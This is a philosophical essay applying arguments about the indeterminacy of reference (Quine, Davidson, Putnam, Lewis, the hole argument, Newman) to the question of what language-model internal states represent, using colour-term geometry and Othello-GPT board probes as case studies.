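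Pietroski points out that two correct temperature scales describe the same temperature, so having both doesn't imply that there is no fact about how hot something is. Similarly, two correct theories of someone's language may describe the same ability to speak it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson took meaning to be the structure that all the competing interpretations share. Quine had concluded that there is no fact about what speakers mean, but Davidson thought there is one as long as this shared structure exists.

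In the analogy, the numbers correspond to the sentences an interpreter uses, and the temperature corresponds to the speaker's thoughts and speech. Whatever the interpretations share is therefore determinate. They share the conditions under which "Asa runs" is true, but they assign different referents to "Asa". Reference is therefore like the number 32 for the freezing point of water, which depends on the choice of scale. Nobody minds that about temperature, but the indeterminacy of reference may not be harmless, because many people would mind if there were no fact about whom they were naming.

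Davidson was willing to accept this because he regarded reference as a theoretical construct, used only to help state when sentences are true. His view is less useful to someone who wants to know what one direction in a network stands for, because it applies to whole sentences and leaves the reference of their parts undetermined.

The analogy has another weakness. "0 degrees" and "32 degrees" don't contradict each other once we name the scales. Davidson tried to reconcile rival reference schemes in a similar way. He treated them as schemes for different languages, each of which the same person can correctly be said to speak. Robert Williams asks what makes "Asa" refer to Asa in one of these languages and to Beth in another. The speaker's behaviour can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both languages.

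Davidson saw that naming a language doesn't settle reference. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, explains the point with a sentence about Roosevelt's plan to pack the Supreme Court. "It was useful" is incomplete, and adding "to Roosevelt" completes it. Adding "in language L" to the word "rabbit" doesn't complete it in the same way. Davidson therefore objected to Quine's phrase "ontological relativity". Bennett thinks Davidson was clearly right, but imagines that Quine would also have denied that naming a language makes reference determinate.

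*On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) defends the analogy, concluding that indeterminacy of reference does have an equivalent in the theory of measurement. Even so, we would need a reason to compare reference with the numbers on a temperature scale, which depend on the choice of scale, instead of with the temperature itself.

### Cats, cherries and whole sentences

A defender of ordinary reference might point to a flaw in the twisted scheme for Asa. If Beth had never existed, Asa could still have run, but nobody would have been Asa's best friend. The two schemes would then differ on whether "Asa runs" is true. Robert Williams notes that one can avoid this by choosing other referents, such as numbers, which many philosophers think exist necessarily.

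Putnam's example, from 1981, deals with such possibilities directly. He takes the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and sorts every possible situation into three cases:

- **Case A:** some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree.
- **Case B:** some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree.
- **Case C:** anything else, so no cat is on any mat.

He then defines two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", which apply to different things in different cases:

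| | What is a cat\* | What is a mat\* | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Cherries | Trees | True | True, because a cherry is on a tree |
| Case B | Cats | Mats | True | True, because a cat is on a mat |
| Case C | Cherries | Quarks | False | False, because no cherry is on a quark |

Case C includes situations in which cherries are on trees. If mats\* were trees in case C, the starred sentence would be true in those situations while the original was false. Making mats\* quarks prevents this, because nothing can be on a quark in the ordinary sense.

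The two sentences have the same truth value in every possible situation. The actual world belongs to case A, so if "cat" meant "cat\*", it would refer to cherries. No one could detect this from the sentence's truth value.

In this example the word "on" keeps its meaning, but the argument works for any predicate. Let *r*(*N*) be what the name *N* refers to, let *E* be the set of things a predicate applies to, and let *f* be a permutation, a one-to-one map that reshuffles all the objects there are. Then

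*r*(*N*) is in *E* if and only if *f*(*r*(*N*)) is in *f*(*E*)

where *f*(*E*) is the set we get by applying *f* to every member of *E*. If we reassign all the names and all the predicates in this way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam's argument is therefore broader than Newman's objection to structural descriptions, which concerns only a theory's terms for unobservable things.

*The Price of Inscrutability* separates two premises in arguments of this kind. The first, a technical claim that can be proved, is that many assignments of reference to words give the right results for whole sentences. The second is that only the results for whole sentences constrain what words refer to. Quine, Davidson and Putnam all accepted some form of the second premise, but it is controversial, and most replies to these arguments reject it.

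Putnam used the permutations to argue against metaphysical realism, not to conclude that "cat" might really refer to cherries. Metaphysical realism holds that the world consists of objects that exist independently of our minds, that truth is a correspondence between our words and those objects, and that even an ideal theory could be false. He thought the permutations showed that a metaphysical realist can't explain how words correspond to one set of objects instead of another.

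### Natural properties and causes

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties are better candidates for reference than others. Being a cat is a fairly natural property, whereas being a cat\* groups cherries with cats according to what is happening on mats elsewhere in the world. On his view, if two assignments fit our use of a word equally well, the one with the more natural properties is correct. Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, describes the position behind this reply as the view that classes of things are real and that the world itself divides them into arbitrary and natural ones.

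Robert Williams reads Lewis's proposal as a preference for simple theories of what people mean. "'Asa' refers to Asa" is simpler than "'Asa' refers to the best friend of Asa". But simplicity depends on the language we write the theory in. We could introduce the name "Fasa" for Asa's best friend and the verb "fruns" for being a runner's best friend. Then "'Asa' refers to Fasa" is as short as "'Asa' refers to Asa".

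Lewis needs a privileged language to rule this out, and he gets one by having its basic words stand for the most fundamental natural properties. A privileged basis similarly removes the choice of axes in a layer. But ReLU privileges certain vehicles of representation, not the properties they might represent, so a network can have a privileged basis without having privileged targets like Lewis's natural properties.

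Naturalness gives a good reason to reject the interpretations involving cherries and quarks. It is less clear that it favours rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, since neither is defined by what happens on distant mats. It also cannot decide between two equally natural candidates.

Another reply is that causes settle reference. Cats, not cherries, caused people to start using the word "cat" and still prompt them to say it. Davidson agreed that such a theory would work if someone could reduce reference to causation, but he was pessimistic about this, and Robert Williams has some sympathy with that view. Such a reduction is hard even for the names of people and furniture. A complete theory would also have to cover numbers, which don't cause anything, and words such as "not" and "most".

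In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam objected more generally that a causal theory doesn't help the realist, because it is as puzzling how "causes" picks out one relation as how "cat" picks out cats. He called the causal theory "just more theory", because the permutation argument still applies if we add the sentence "'cat' refers to whatever causes us to use it in the right way" to everything else we believe. The argument gives "causes" a different meaning, causes\*, on which the new sentence is true and "cat" still refers to cherries.

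Lewis answered that this confuses two demands. A causal theorist requires the right interpretation to link words to the things that actually cause their use, not just to make the sentence about causes true. The twisted scheme makes that sentence true by changing what "causes" means, but it still links "cat" to cherries, and cherries don't cause people to say "cat".

I think Lewis is right about this, and a network makes the point easier to see. Light reflected from a cat reaches a camera, and the resulting photograph produces an activation vector in the network. This happens whatever anybody means by "causes". Putnam could still ask how a researcher describing this process manages to refer to causes instead of causes\*, but that is a question about the researcher's language. It would arise equally for a researcher describing a thermometer, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a network's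 states have definite content.

Van Fraassen gives a different reply, which Cheng and Read find persuasive. He argues that a speaker of English can't coherently deny that "cats" refers to cats. To reinterpret my own language, I would need to describe a map from my words to things in the world. If I have no description of those things apart from my own words, I can't specify the map. If I do have one, I can check whether the usual assignment is correct, and it doesn't matter that my theory would also be true on some other assignment.

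This reply doesn't extend to someone else's language. As Cheng and Read explain, van Fraassen accepts that anthropologists with recordings of an alien language can describe rival assignments of reference in their own words. Researchers who interpret a network are in the same position. They can describe one scheme on which a direction stands for animal-likeness and another on which it stands for furriness, so they need a different reply, based on causes, function or natural properties.

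### The hole argument

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, moving things among points seems to leave everything observable unchanged. Pooley (2020) explains in *The Hole Argument* that physicists usually present the theory using one mathematical object, the manifold, to represent all the points of spacetime, which are places at particular times. A second object, the metric, gives the distances and durations along paths between these points. Further objects represent matter, such as stars.

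Imagine a board of numbered dots with an elastic transparent film on top. The dots are the points of spacetime. The film shows the stars and rays of light, along with marks that give the distances between them. Suppose we stretch the film smoothly within one patch, called the hole, and nowhere else. The distance marks move with the stars, so every star is still the same marked distance from every other. The only change is in which dots lie under which parts of the film.

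If the first arrangement satisfies Einstein's equations, so does the second, and no observation could distinguish them. But someone who believes that the points exist independently of the matter and light seems forced to say that the arrangements differ, because a star is at dot 17 in one and at dot 18 in the other. If the hole lies in the future, the laws and everything that has happened so far don't together determine which dot the star will occupy.

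Einstein first used an argument of this kind against theories whose equations keep the same form in any coordinates. He later accepted such theories and held that their physical content consists of facts about which things meet. In 1987, John Earman and John Norton revived the argument and used it against the view that spacetime points exist independently of matter.

Some philosophers have regarded the hole argument as a special case of Putnam's. Cheng and Read disagree, following earlier work by Pooley. Suppose points A and B are spacelike separated, which means not even light could travel from one to the other. Points C and D are timelike separated, which means something slower than light could travel between them.

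To apply Putnam's argument, we let the name "A" refer to C, "B" to D, and the other way round. We also let "spacelike separated" apply to the pair C and D and "timelike separated" to the pair A and B. The sentence "A is spacelike separated from B" is still true, and nothing in spacetime has changed. In the hole argument, the names continue to refer to the same points, but a different pair of points is now spacelike separated. The same sentence can then go from true to false:

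| | What names refer to | What predicates apply to | "A is spacelike separated from B" | What is described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's permutation | Changes | Changes | Stays true | One situation |
| Hole argument | Stays fixed | Changes | Can become false | Two apparently different situations |

One could object that leaving every name alone is a trivial permutation, so the hole argument is a case of Putnam's argument. Cheng and Read reply that two arguments can both use permutations and still be different. Putnam redescribes one situation, whereas the hole argument relies on a feature of general relativity that links two situations that at first seem distinct.

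They say "at first" because the difference may not be real. James Weatherall argues that we should compare the two models by matching each mark on the film with itself, wherever it has moved. The models then match in every respect. The apparent difference comes from comparing them dot by dot, which he thinks goes beyond the theory. Cheng and Read are not convinced, because the mathematics that physicists normally use to build the models also allows the dot-by-dot comparison.

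### Which map changes

The difference between these arguments suggests that we can test any claim that two descriptions of a network are equivalent by checking which maps change and which stay fixed. A network has a map from inputs to vehicles, another from vehicles to readings, and a content assignment that maps vehicles to targets.

Suppose a small network receives photographs of Asa, Beth and Carl and has learned which of them run. It turns each person's photographs into a vector, and a reader *w* gives 1 for a runner and 0 for anyone else. The table compares the quarter turn used earlier with the twisted scheme from Davidson's case:

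| | Original | Rotated | Reinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from photographs of Asa | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Vector from photographs of Beth | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Vector from photographs of Carl | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reader *w* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Readings for the three | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| What the three vectors stand for | Asa, Beth, Carl | Asa, Beth, Carl | Beth, Carl, Asa |
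| What a reading of 1 stands for | Is a runner | Is a runner | Is a runner's best friend |

The rotation changes the first two maps together, and the content assignment moves with the vehicles. If we rotate the vectors but leave the assignment fixed, we get something like the hole argument. Photographs of Beth produced the vector (0, 1) in the original network, but photographs of Asa produce it in the rotated one. Someone who still takes it to stand for Beth will read the network as representing that Beth runs, which is false.

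The parallel also shows why the rotated network is a different object from the original. Philosophers can doubt whether points of spacetime exist apart from matter, but a computer stores the first coordinate of a vector in a particular place. We can therefore compare the two networks neuron by neuron and see that they store different values. If we instead match each vector with its rotated counterpart, we find the same pattern of causes and uses in both.

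The reinterpretation changes only the third map and leaves the vectors, the reader and every weight as they were. It is a case of Putnam's argument, because the change in what the vectors stand for compensates for the change in what the reading stands for. The earlier relabelling of "animal-like" as "furry" had no compensating change, so it altered whether the network was right about a lizard.

No experiment inside the network can refute the compensated scheme. Suppose we replace the vector (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the reading falls from 1 to 0. On the standard scheme, the first vector refers to Asa, who runs, and the second to Beth, who doesn't. On the compensated scheme, the first refers to Beth, who is a runner's best friend, and the second to Carl, who isn't. Both schemes predict the fall, and they differ only in how they relate the vectors to people outside the network. On a causal theory,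 the standard scheme has strong support because photographs of Asa produce (1, 0), whereas on the compensated scheme every photograph produces a state about someone other than the person in it.

### Two kinds of relativity

Quine's comparison supports an argument from coordinate freedom to indeterminate content only if reference is relative in the same way that coordinates are. In that case, if we could freely choose a network's axes, we could also freely choose what its representations refer to.

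The best case for this premise begins with the fact that reference and coordinate systems both involve a family of descriptions connected by one-to-one maps that preserve something. Rotations preserve readings, and Putnam's permutations preserve the truth values of sentences. In physics, we usually treat whatever varies with the choice of coordinates as a product of the description. If only whole sentences constrained reference, reference would vary in the same way, and we could reasonably treat it as a product of the description too. Quine can add that we can't say what a word really refers to without using other words, just as we can't say where something is without mentioning something else.

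Once we choose a frame of reference, an object's position in it is definite, and we can choose a frame by pointing at physical things. But if Quine is right, choosing a background language doesn't settle reference in the same way, because the reference of its own words is equally open. Quine accepts the resulting regress of background languages and thinks that position has a similar one. However, a theory of position can end the regress with relations among physical things. To end its own regress in the same way, a theory of reference would have to appeal to relations between words and things, such as causal relations, and these might favour one scheme of reference over the others.

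A more serious objection is that freedom of coordinates and freedom of reference are independent. There are six ways to assign Asa, Beth and Carl to the three vectors, and each assignment has a compensating meaning for the reader. There would still be six if the layer's axes were fixed, and there are six for every rotated copy. So a network with no coordinate freedom is just as open to Putnam's argument as one with complete freedom. Conversely, a layer can allow any rotation even when causes or training have fixed what every state stands for.

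If we rotate a network and move the assignment with the vehicles, the target also stays the same, whereas reinterpreting the network changes the target. Coordinate freedom therefore can't show that reinterpretation is harmless. To show that, we need a separate premise, that only the correctness of whole outputs constrains what internal states stand for. Quine and Davidson defended a premise of this kind for words, based on what speakers' behaviour can reveal.

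Even with that premise, the argument wouldn't show that a network's content is less determinate than a person's, because it applies to any system of representations with names and predicates, including English. Someone who accepts it can't consistently use it to say that a network's concept of a cat is indeterminate but their own is not.

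## One structure, two domains: colours and colour words

Putnam's cats\* are contrived, which gives us some reason to prefer ordinary cats. But in a language model trained only on text, the vectors for colour terms have two ordinary interpretations. Their arrangement may match the colours, and it may also match how people use colour words. If both matches are equally good, we can't tell from the structure inside the network whether it is about colours or colour words.

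### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations among its events, but not what the events or the relations are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what a blind person could learn about a picture.

Newman calls two systems the same in structure if they are isomorphic. Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cal, Cal knows Dee and Dee knows Ann, but the other two pairs have never met. We can give a teapot, a whale, a stamp and the Moon the same structure by defining a relation as a list of pairs: teapot and whale, whale and stamp, stamp and Moon, Moon and teapot. We can do this for any structure and any collection of the right size. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure,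 we know little more than how many things there are.

Russell could demand a real relation instead of an arbitrary list of pairs. Newman answers with an example of four events named *a*, α, β and γ, in a structure where *a* is related to each of the others and no other pair is related. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" fits this pattern and isn't just a list. It is trivial, but Russell holds that we know only the pattern of the world's relations, so he cannot tell trivial relations from important ones.

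Newman concludes that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. He doesn't conclude that the world has no definite structure. Russell wrote to him about the objection in April 1928. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2017) argues that the published text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

The objection applies to language models too. If a layer has 18 vectors for 18 colour terms, and any relation may count, the vectors match the holes of a golf course as well as they match the colours. We can avoid this by choosing the relations in advance, for example the distance between two vectors and how different the corresponding colours look. An experiment could then show that the distances don't match the differences in appearance.

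Newman's remedy doesn't help when two domains each have a natural relation that matches the vectors. For example, colours differ in how they look, and colour words differ in how people use them.

### Colours and directions in earlier models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of colours in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They located the colours in CIELAB, a space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds roughly to how different they look. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, the researchers averaged the positions of the chips that people had given that name.

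To get a vector for each name, they ran the models on 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the results. They compared the similarities between the vectors with the similarities between the colours. The rank correlation for BERT's best layer was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they shuffled the colours, no correlation was statistically significant.

They also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB. For BERT's best layer, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than a map fitted to shuffled colours.

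Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Some of the comparison vectors recorded only how strongly each colour term was associated with the words around it. Their advantage over shuffled colours was 70 to 72 points, and their best rank correlation was 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that text alone can yield some of the structure of perceived colour. They think a complete isomorphism is unlikely, and they don't say whether the vectors represent colours or words.

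*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether models could attach a whole set of words to a new domain after seeing only part of it. For colours, the prompt gave the names and RGB codes of six basic colours and 57 others from one region of colour space. The model then had to name colours from elsewhere in that space. For compass directions, the prompt showed grids of zeros containing a single 1, with labels such as "north" and "east", and the model had to label grids for directions such as "south" and "west".

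Models might have memorised the usual codes and grids, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated each domain. If the prompt labels the right-hand side of the grid "north", for instance, "south" should be on the left. For a third test, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations between them. For left, right, up, down, top and bottom, they swapped paired terms instead of rotating the grid. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-3, their largest model at 175 billion parameters, included the right word among three answers:

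| Words | Original | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34 | 36 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 60 | 61 | 9 |
| Spatial terms | 64 | 65 | 21 |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones and much worse in the random ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) presents as the natural explanation that GPT-3 had learned a representation of the structure of colour space, because a memorised table of codes would be no use after a rotation. But a model that had learned only how the uses of colour words are related could also have produced these results, if it could match those relations to the numbers in the prompt.

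The experiment also shows that the structure alone did not determine which way north was. The same relations among "north", "south", "east" and "west" fitted every rotated grid, and the examples in the prompt settled the direction. Those examples connected "north" only with the position of a digit in a piece of text. Patel and Pavlick accept that a model trained only on text does not learn concepts connected to the world outside text. They suggest that its concepts may be nearly isomorphic to concepts that are, which would make the connection easier to teach.

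### Newer evidence

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, compared judgements of how different 93 colours are from one another. GPT-4 rated every pair from the colours' numerical codes, and 426 people with typical colour vision rated pairs by eye. Using only these ratings, with no information about which colour was which, a program matched GPT-4's colours to the people's so that the two sets of ratings agreed as closely as possible. It matched 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly, compared with 11.8 per cent with ratings from the older GPT-3.5 and about 1 per cent for guessing.

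A structure as detailed as GPT-4's leaves little freedom to exchange one colour for another. But it doesn't determine whether it represents colours or colour words, because the word "red" has the same place among the words as red has among the colours. Kawakita and colleagues also studied GPT-4's answers rather than its activations, and they say it is unclear whether the model's internal representations are similar to ours.

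*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined every layer of six newer models. For English descriptions in samples of 122, the match with CIELAB in five of the models peaked between 0.20 and 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The peak was usually at or near the first layer, and by the last layer the match fell to between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached peaks three to four times as high as those without one, such as "dull teal".

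Different languages agreed with one another more closely. When the researchers compared a model's arrangements of the same colours in two languages, the average match was 0.56 to 0.71 at the start and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. They conclude that the models' geometry reflects regularities in how languages name colours rather than the organisation of perceived colour.

This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Speakers of different languages see much the same colours, so agreement between languages could come from the colours as easily as from the words. A weak match with CIELAB doesn't exclude a good match with human judgements, because those judgements can match CIELAB poorly too. Kawakita and colleagues managed to pair only 4.3 per cent of the colours in CIELAB with those in people's judgements. Loyola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the models to find out what the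 geometry does.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model's arrangement of words would match the world in the case of months, which language models arrange in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that this pattern produces a circle in simple word-vector models, and found close agreement with larger language models.

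The circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. If "snow" appears more often with January and February than with July, that helps place the two winter months together. So the circle comes from word statistics, as we would expect on the rival reading, but the seasons partly shape those statistics.

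### Two conditions on a useful match

Iwan Williams uses the results of Abdou and colleagues to show why a model's vectors can match colours without representing them. The match could be a coincidence. More plausibly, the model could rely on a match between its vectors and the statistics of colour words. Those statistics also match the colours, so the vectors would match the colours as a side effect.

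Following Shea, Williams requires an exploited correspondence, which must meet two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, is that the system's processing responds to the internal relations in question. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and the order of their hues happens to match the order of some things in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so the hues represent nothing.

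Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment on capital cities by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model was about to name Poland's capital, its later layers added a vector to the activations, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it could also turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. These models seem to respond to at least some differences between vectors, but the experiment doesn't show that any model responds to distances between colour terms.

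The second condition, success relevance, requires that how well the system does its task depend on how closely its internal structure matches the external one. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might even respond to those internal distances. But the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies, so its brain doesn't represent them.

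To apply the second condition to a language model, we need to know what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news has hardly spread, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does an existing model. The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely one.

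### How training affects the task

Williams identifies a system's task by looking at the process that gave it its dispositions. In next-token training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that comes next and adjusts the weights. A false continuation that is common in the text scores as well as a true one. On Williams's view, a model with no other training has the task of producing likely text.

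Many models are then trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, for instance on how helpful and honest they are. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. An answer can lose a comparison because it is false. Williams therefore thinks such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers, and that "Warsaw" can then be a failure.

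A model's overall task doesn't determine what each internal state represents. A model that only predicts text could work out a country's true capital as an intermediate step. If the text were in the voice of someone bad at geography, the model could start from the true capital and then adjust its answer. Or it could rely on patterns among the words "Poland", "France", "Warsaw" and "Paris" and never represent a city.

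Williams proposes an experiment to decide between the two domains. Researchers would change a layer's geometry to match the facts better, then separately change it to match the word statistics better, and see which change helps the model more. A change helps a model trained only on text if the model then predicts the next word more accurately, and helps one trained on feedback if its answers become more truthful.

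Suppose "red" and "green" occur in similar contexts because of traffic lights and Christmas decorations, although the colours look very different. Moving the two words' vectors apart would improve the match with the colours, and moving them closer together would improve the match with how the words are used. Abdou and colleagues found that the two structures do sometimes diverge. Colour terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched CIELAB less well.

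An earlier study by Chen and colleagues comes close to this experiment. They moved a model's activations for a city away from the position that fitted its latitude and longitude, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. As Williams points out, they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

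### Why changing the basis doesn't help

Suppose a layer holds the vectors (0, 0) for "red", (0, 5) for "orange" and (12, 0) for "blue", and that both domains match it perfectly:

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Difference between the colours | Difference in how people use the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 5 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Red and blue | 12 | 120 | 0.12 |
| Orange and blue | 13 | 130 | 0.13 |

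A quarter turn moves the vectors to (0, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 12). The distances are still 5, 12 and 13, so both matches remain perfect. If we instead double the second coordinate of the original vectors, the distances become 10, 12 and about 15.6, which worsens both matches by the same amount.

The same goes for every other change of basis. Both assignments can move with the vectors, as in the stretched classifier, and a change of axes can't affect the link between each colour and its word, which lies outside the network. So no choice of axes can favour one target over the other. Even a privileged basis with a single neuron active only for "red" wouldn't settle whether that neuron stood for the colour or the word.

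### What could decide between the colour and the word

The vectors' structure fits both colours and colour words. We can conclude from this that there is no fact about which they stand for only if we also assume that structure alone fixes content. Few structural theorists accept that assumption, for the reason Newman gave.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend the closest respectable view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that a state's meaning arises from its conceptual role, which depends on its relations to other internal states, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. On their view, a vector can have this kind of meaning even if nothing determines its external target.

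A causal theory appeals to causes as well as structure. The model's vector for "red" occurs because the word "red" is in the input, which favours the word as the vector's content. But the word is in the training text partly because people have seen red things, so a theory that traces causes further back could favour the colour. Williams notes a difficulty with going further back, which is that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so a word is an unreliable sign that the thing is present. A causal theorist still has to explain which cause in the chain the vector represents.

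The way later layers use the vectors also helps determine whether they represent colours or colour words, but only where the two domains differ. Suppose a model finds the colour between red and yellow by taking the midpoint of their vectors, and outputs "orange". Orange lies between red and yellow as a colour, but the word "orange" may also lie between "red" and "yellow" in how people use it, in which case this use of the vectors fits both domains equally well.

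A model's training history can favour interpreting its internal states as representing the world rather than words, as Williams argues for models trained on human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree with him about feedback and argue that next-token training alone may have the same effect in limited domains. Predicting some text successfully depends on facts about the world, so training on that text can favour internal states that track those facts. A report of which paints someone mixed and what colour resulted might be an example.

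Both arguments leave cases undecided. People can reward only answers they believe to be true, and in Williams's story most of them still believe Warsaw is the capital. Feedback may also leave the colour vectors arranged much as they were after earlier training. Where word statistics predict the text as well as the facts do, next-token training gives no reason to prefer a state that tracks the facts.

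Images connect a model to colour without words. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with human judgements of 93 colours, and only CLIP models matched the human judgements in fine detail. But CLIP learns from images with captions, so the words may have influenced how it groups colours. Abdou and colleagues found no major differences between text-only models and two models that also used images or video, though they call those experiments preliminary.

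Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that access to images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a connection with the world. Access to images also adds to the things that a state might represent. A white wall at sunset reflects orange light, so a state that responds to a photograph of the wall might represent the white paint or the orange light.

These replies are stronger when combined. If a model receives pictures, uses its colour vectors to describe them and learns from people who correct its mistakes, then the causes, uses and history of those vectors all support the view that they represent colours rather than colour words. A model trained only to predict text, in a domain where the words have always agreed with the facts, is much harder to interpret.

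Suppose such a model learned about Poland before the capital moved from Warsaw, and has no separate step for working out the true capital. While the words and the facts agreed perfectly, no intervention could have improved the model's match with one without improving its match with the other. After the move, "Warsaw" is still the more likely word, as both assignments predict. But on the first assignment, the model's internal state correctly represents which words go together, while on the second, the same state is an outdated representation of where the capital is. It still happens to help the model predict what people write. Unless a causal theory can determine how far back to trace the state's causes, there may be no fact about which assignment is right.

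## Domains that map onto themselves: Othello boards and a ring of orientations

Colours and colour words are two domains with a similar structure. A single domain can also offer several equally good targets if it has an automorphism, like the swap of eagles and snakes in the vervet example. Researchers have trained networks on domains with exact symmetries, including the board game Othello and the directions around a circle.

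### Four ways to lay an Othello board over itself

Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Black's legal first moves are c4, d3, e6 and f5.

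A square board has eight symmetries, counting the one that leaves everything in place. All eight preserve the rules for moving, which mention only empty squares and straight lines, but only four preserve the opening position. A quarter turn, for example, puts black discs where the white ones were. If *x* is the column and *y* the row, the four are:

| Symmetry | Where (*x*, *y*) goes | f5 | d6 | a1 | h1 |
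|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (*x*, *y*) | f5 | d6 | a1 | h1 |
| Half turn | (9 − *x*, 9 − *y*) | c4 | e3 | h8 | a8 |
| Reflection in the diagonal a1–h8 | (*y*, *x*) | e6 | f4 | a1 | a8 |
| Reflection in the diagonal h1–a8 | (9 − *y*, 9 − *x*) | d3 | c5 | h8 | h1 |

The symmetries of Othello's starting position map the four possible first moves onto one another. If Black plays f5 and White answers d6, the opening is the same, up to rotation or reflection, as c4 e3, e6 f4 or d3 c5. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) counted symmetrical positions as identical, which reduced the work of proving that perfect play ends in a draw.

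Suppose a program picks every move at random from the legal ones. Black has four first moves and White has three replies to each, so the opening f5 d6 has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Its three images have the same probability, because a symmetry never changes the number of legal moves. For the same reason, a game of any length has the same probability as each of its images.

A network could learn only from such games, with an arbitrary number in place of each square's name. Four ways of assigning the numbers to squares on a board would then make the same sequences legal. Swapping only a few squares changes which sequences are legal. For example, if we swap only f5 and c4, the opening f5 d6 becomes c4 d6, which is illegal because a white disc on d6 would trap nothing.

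### What the Othello networks learned

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of this kind, Othello-GPT. They represented each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled before play begins. The tokens carried no information about which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million random games and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

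The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the board position from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares. When they changed the activations so that the probe gave a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position.

These probes were non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

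Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied how the squares are arranged inside the network by fitting a probe with one vector for each square. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board, and most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal. The row and column gaps between two squares explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 and 3 per cent in two controls. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself keeps separate vectors for squares.

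These relations are the same on all four assignments. A half turn leaves the gaps between two squares unchanged, and a diagonal reflection only swaps the row and column gaps. The results are good evidence that the network represents the layout of a board, but they don't show which way round the board is.

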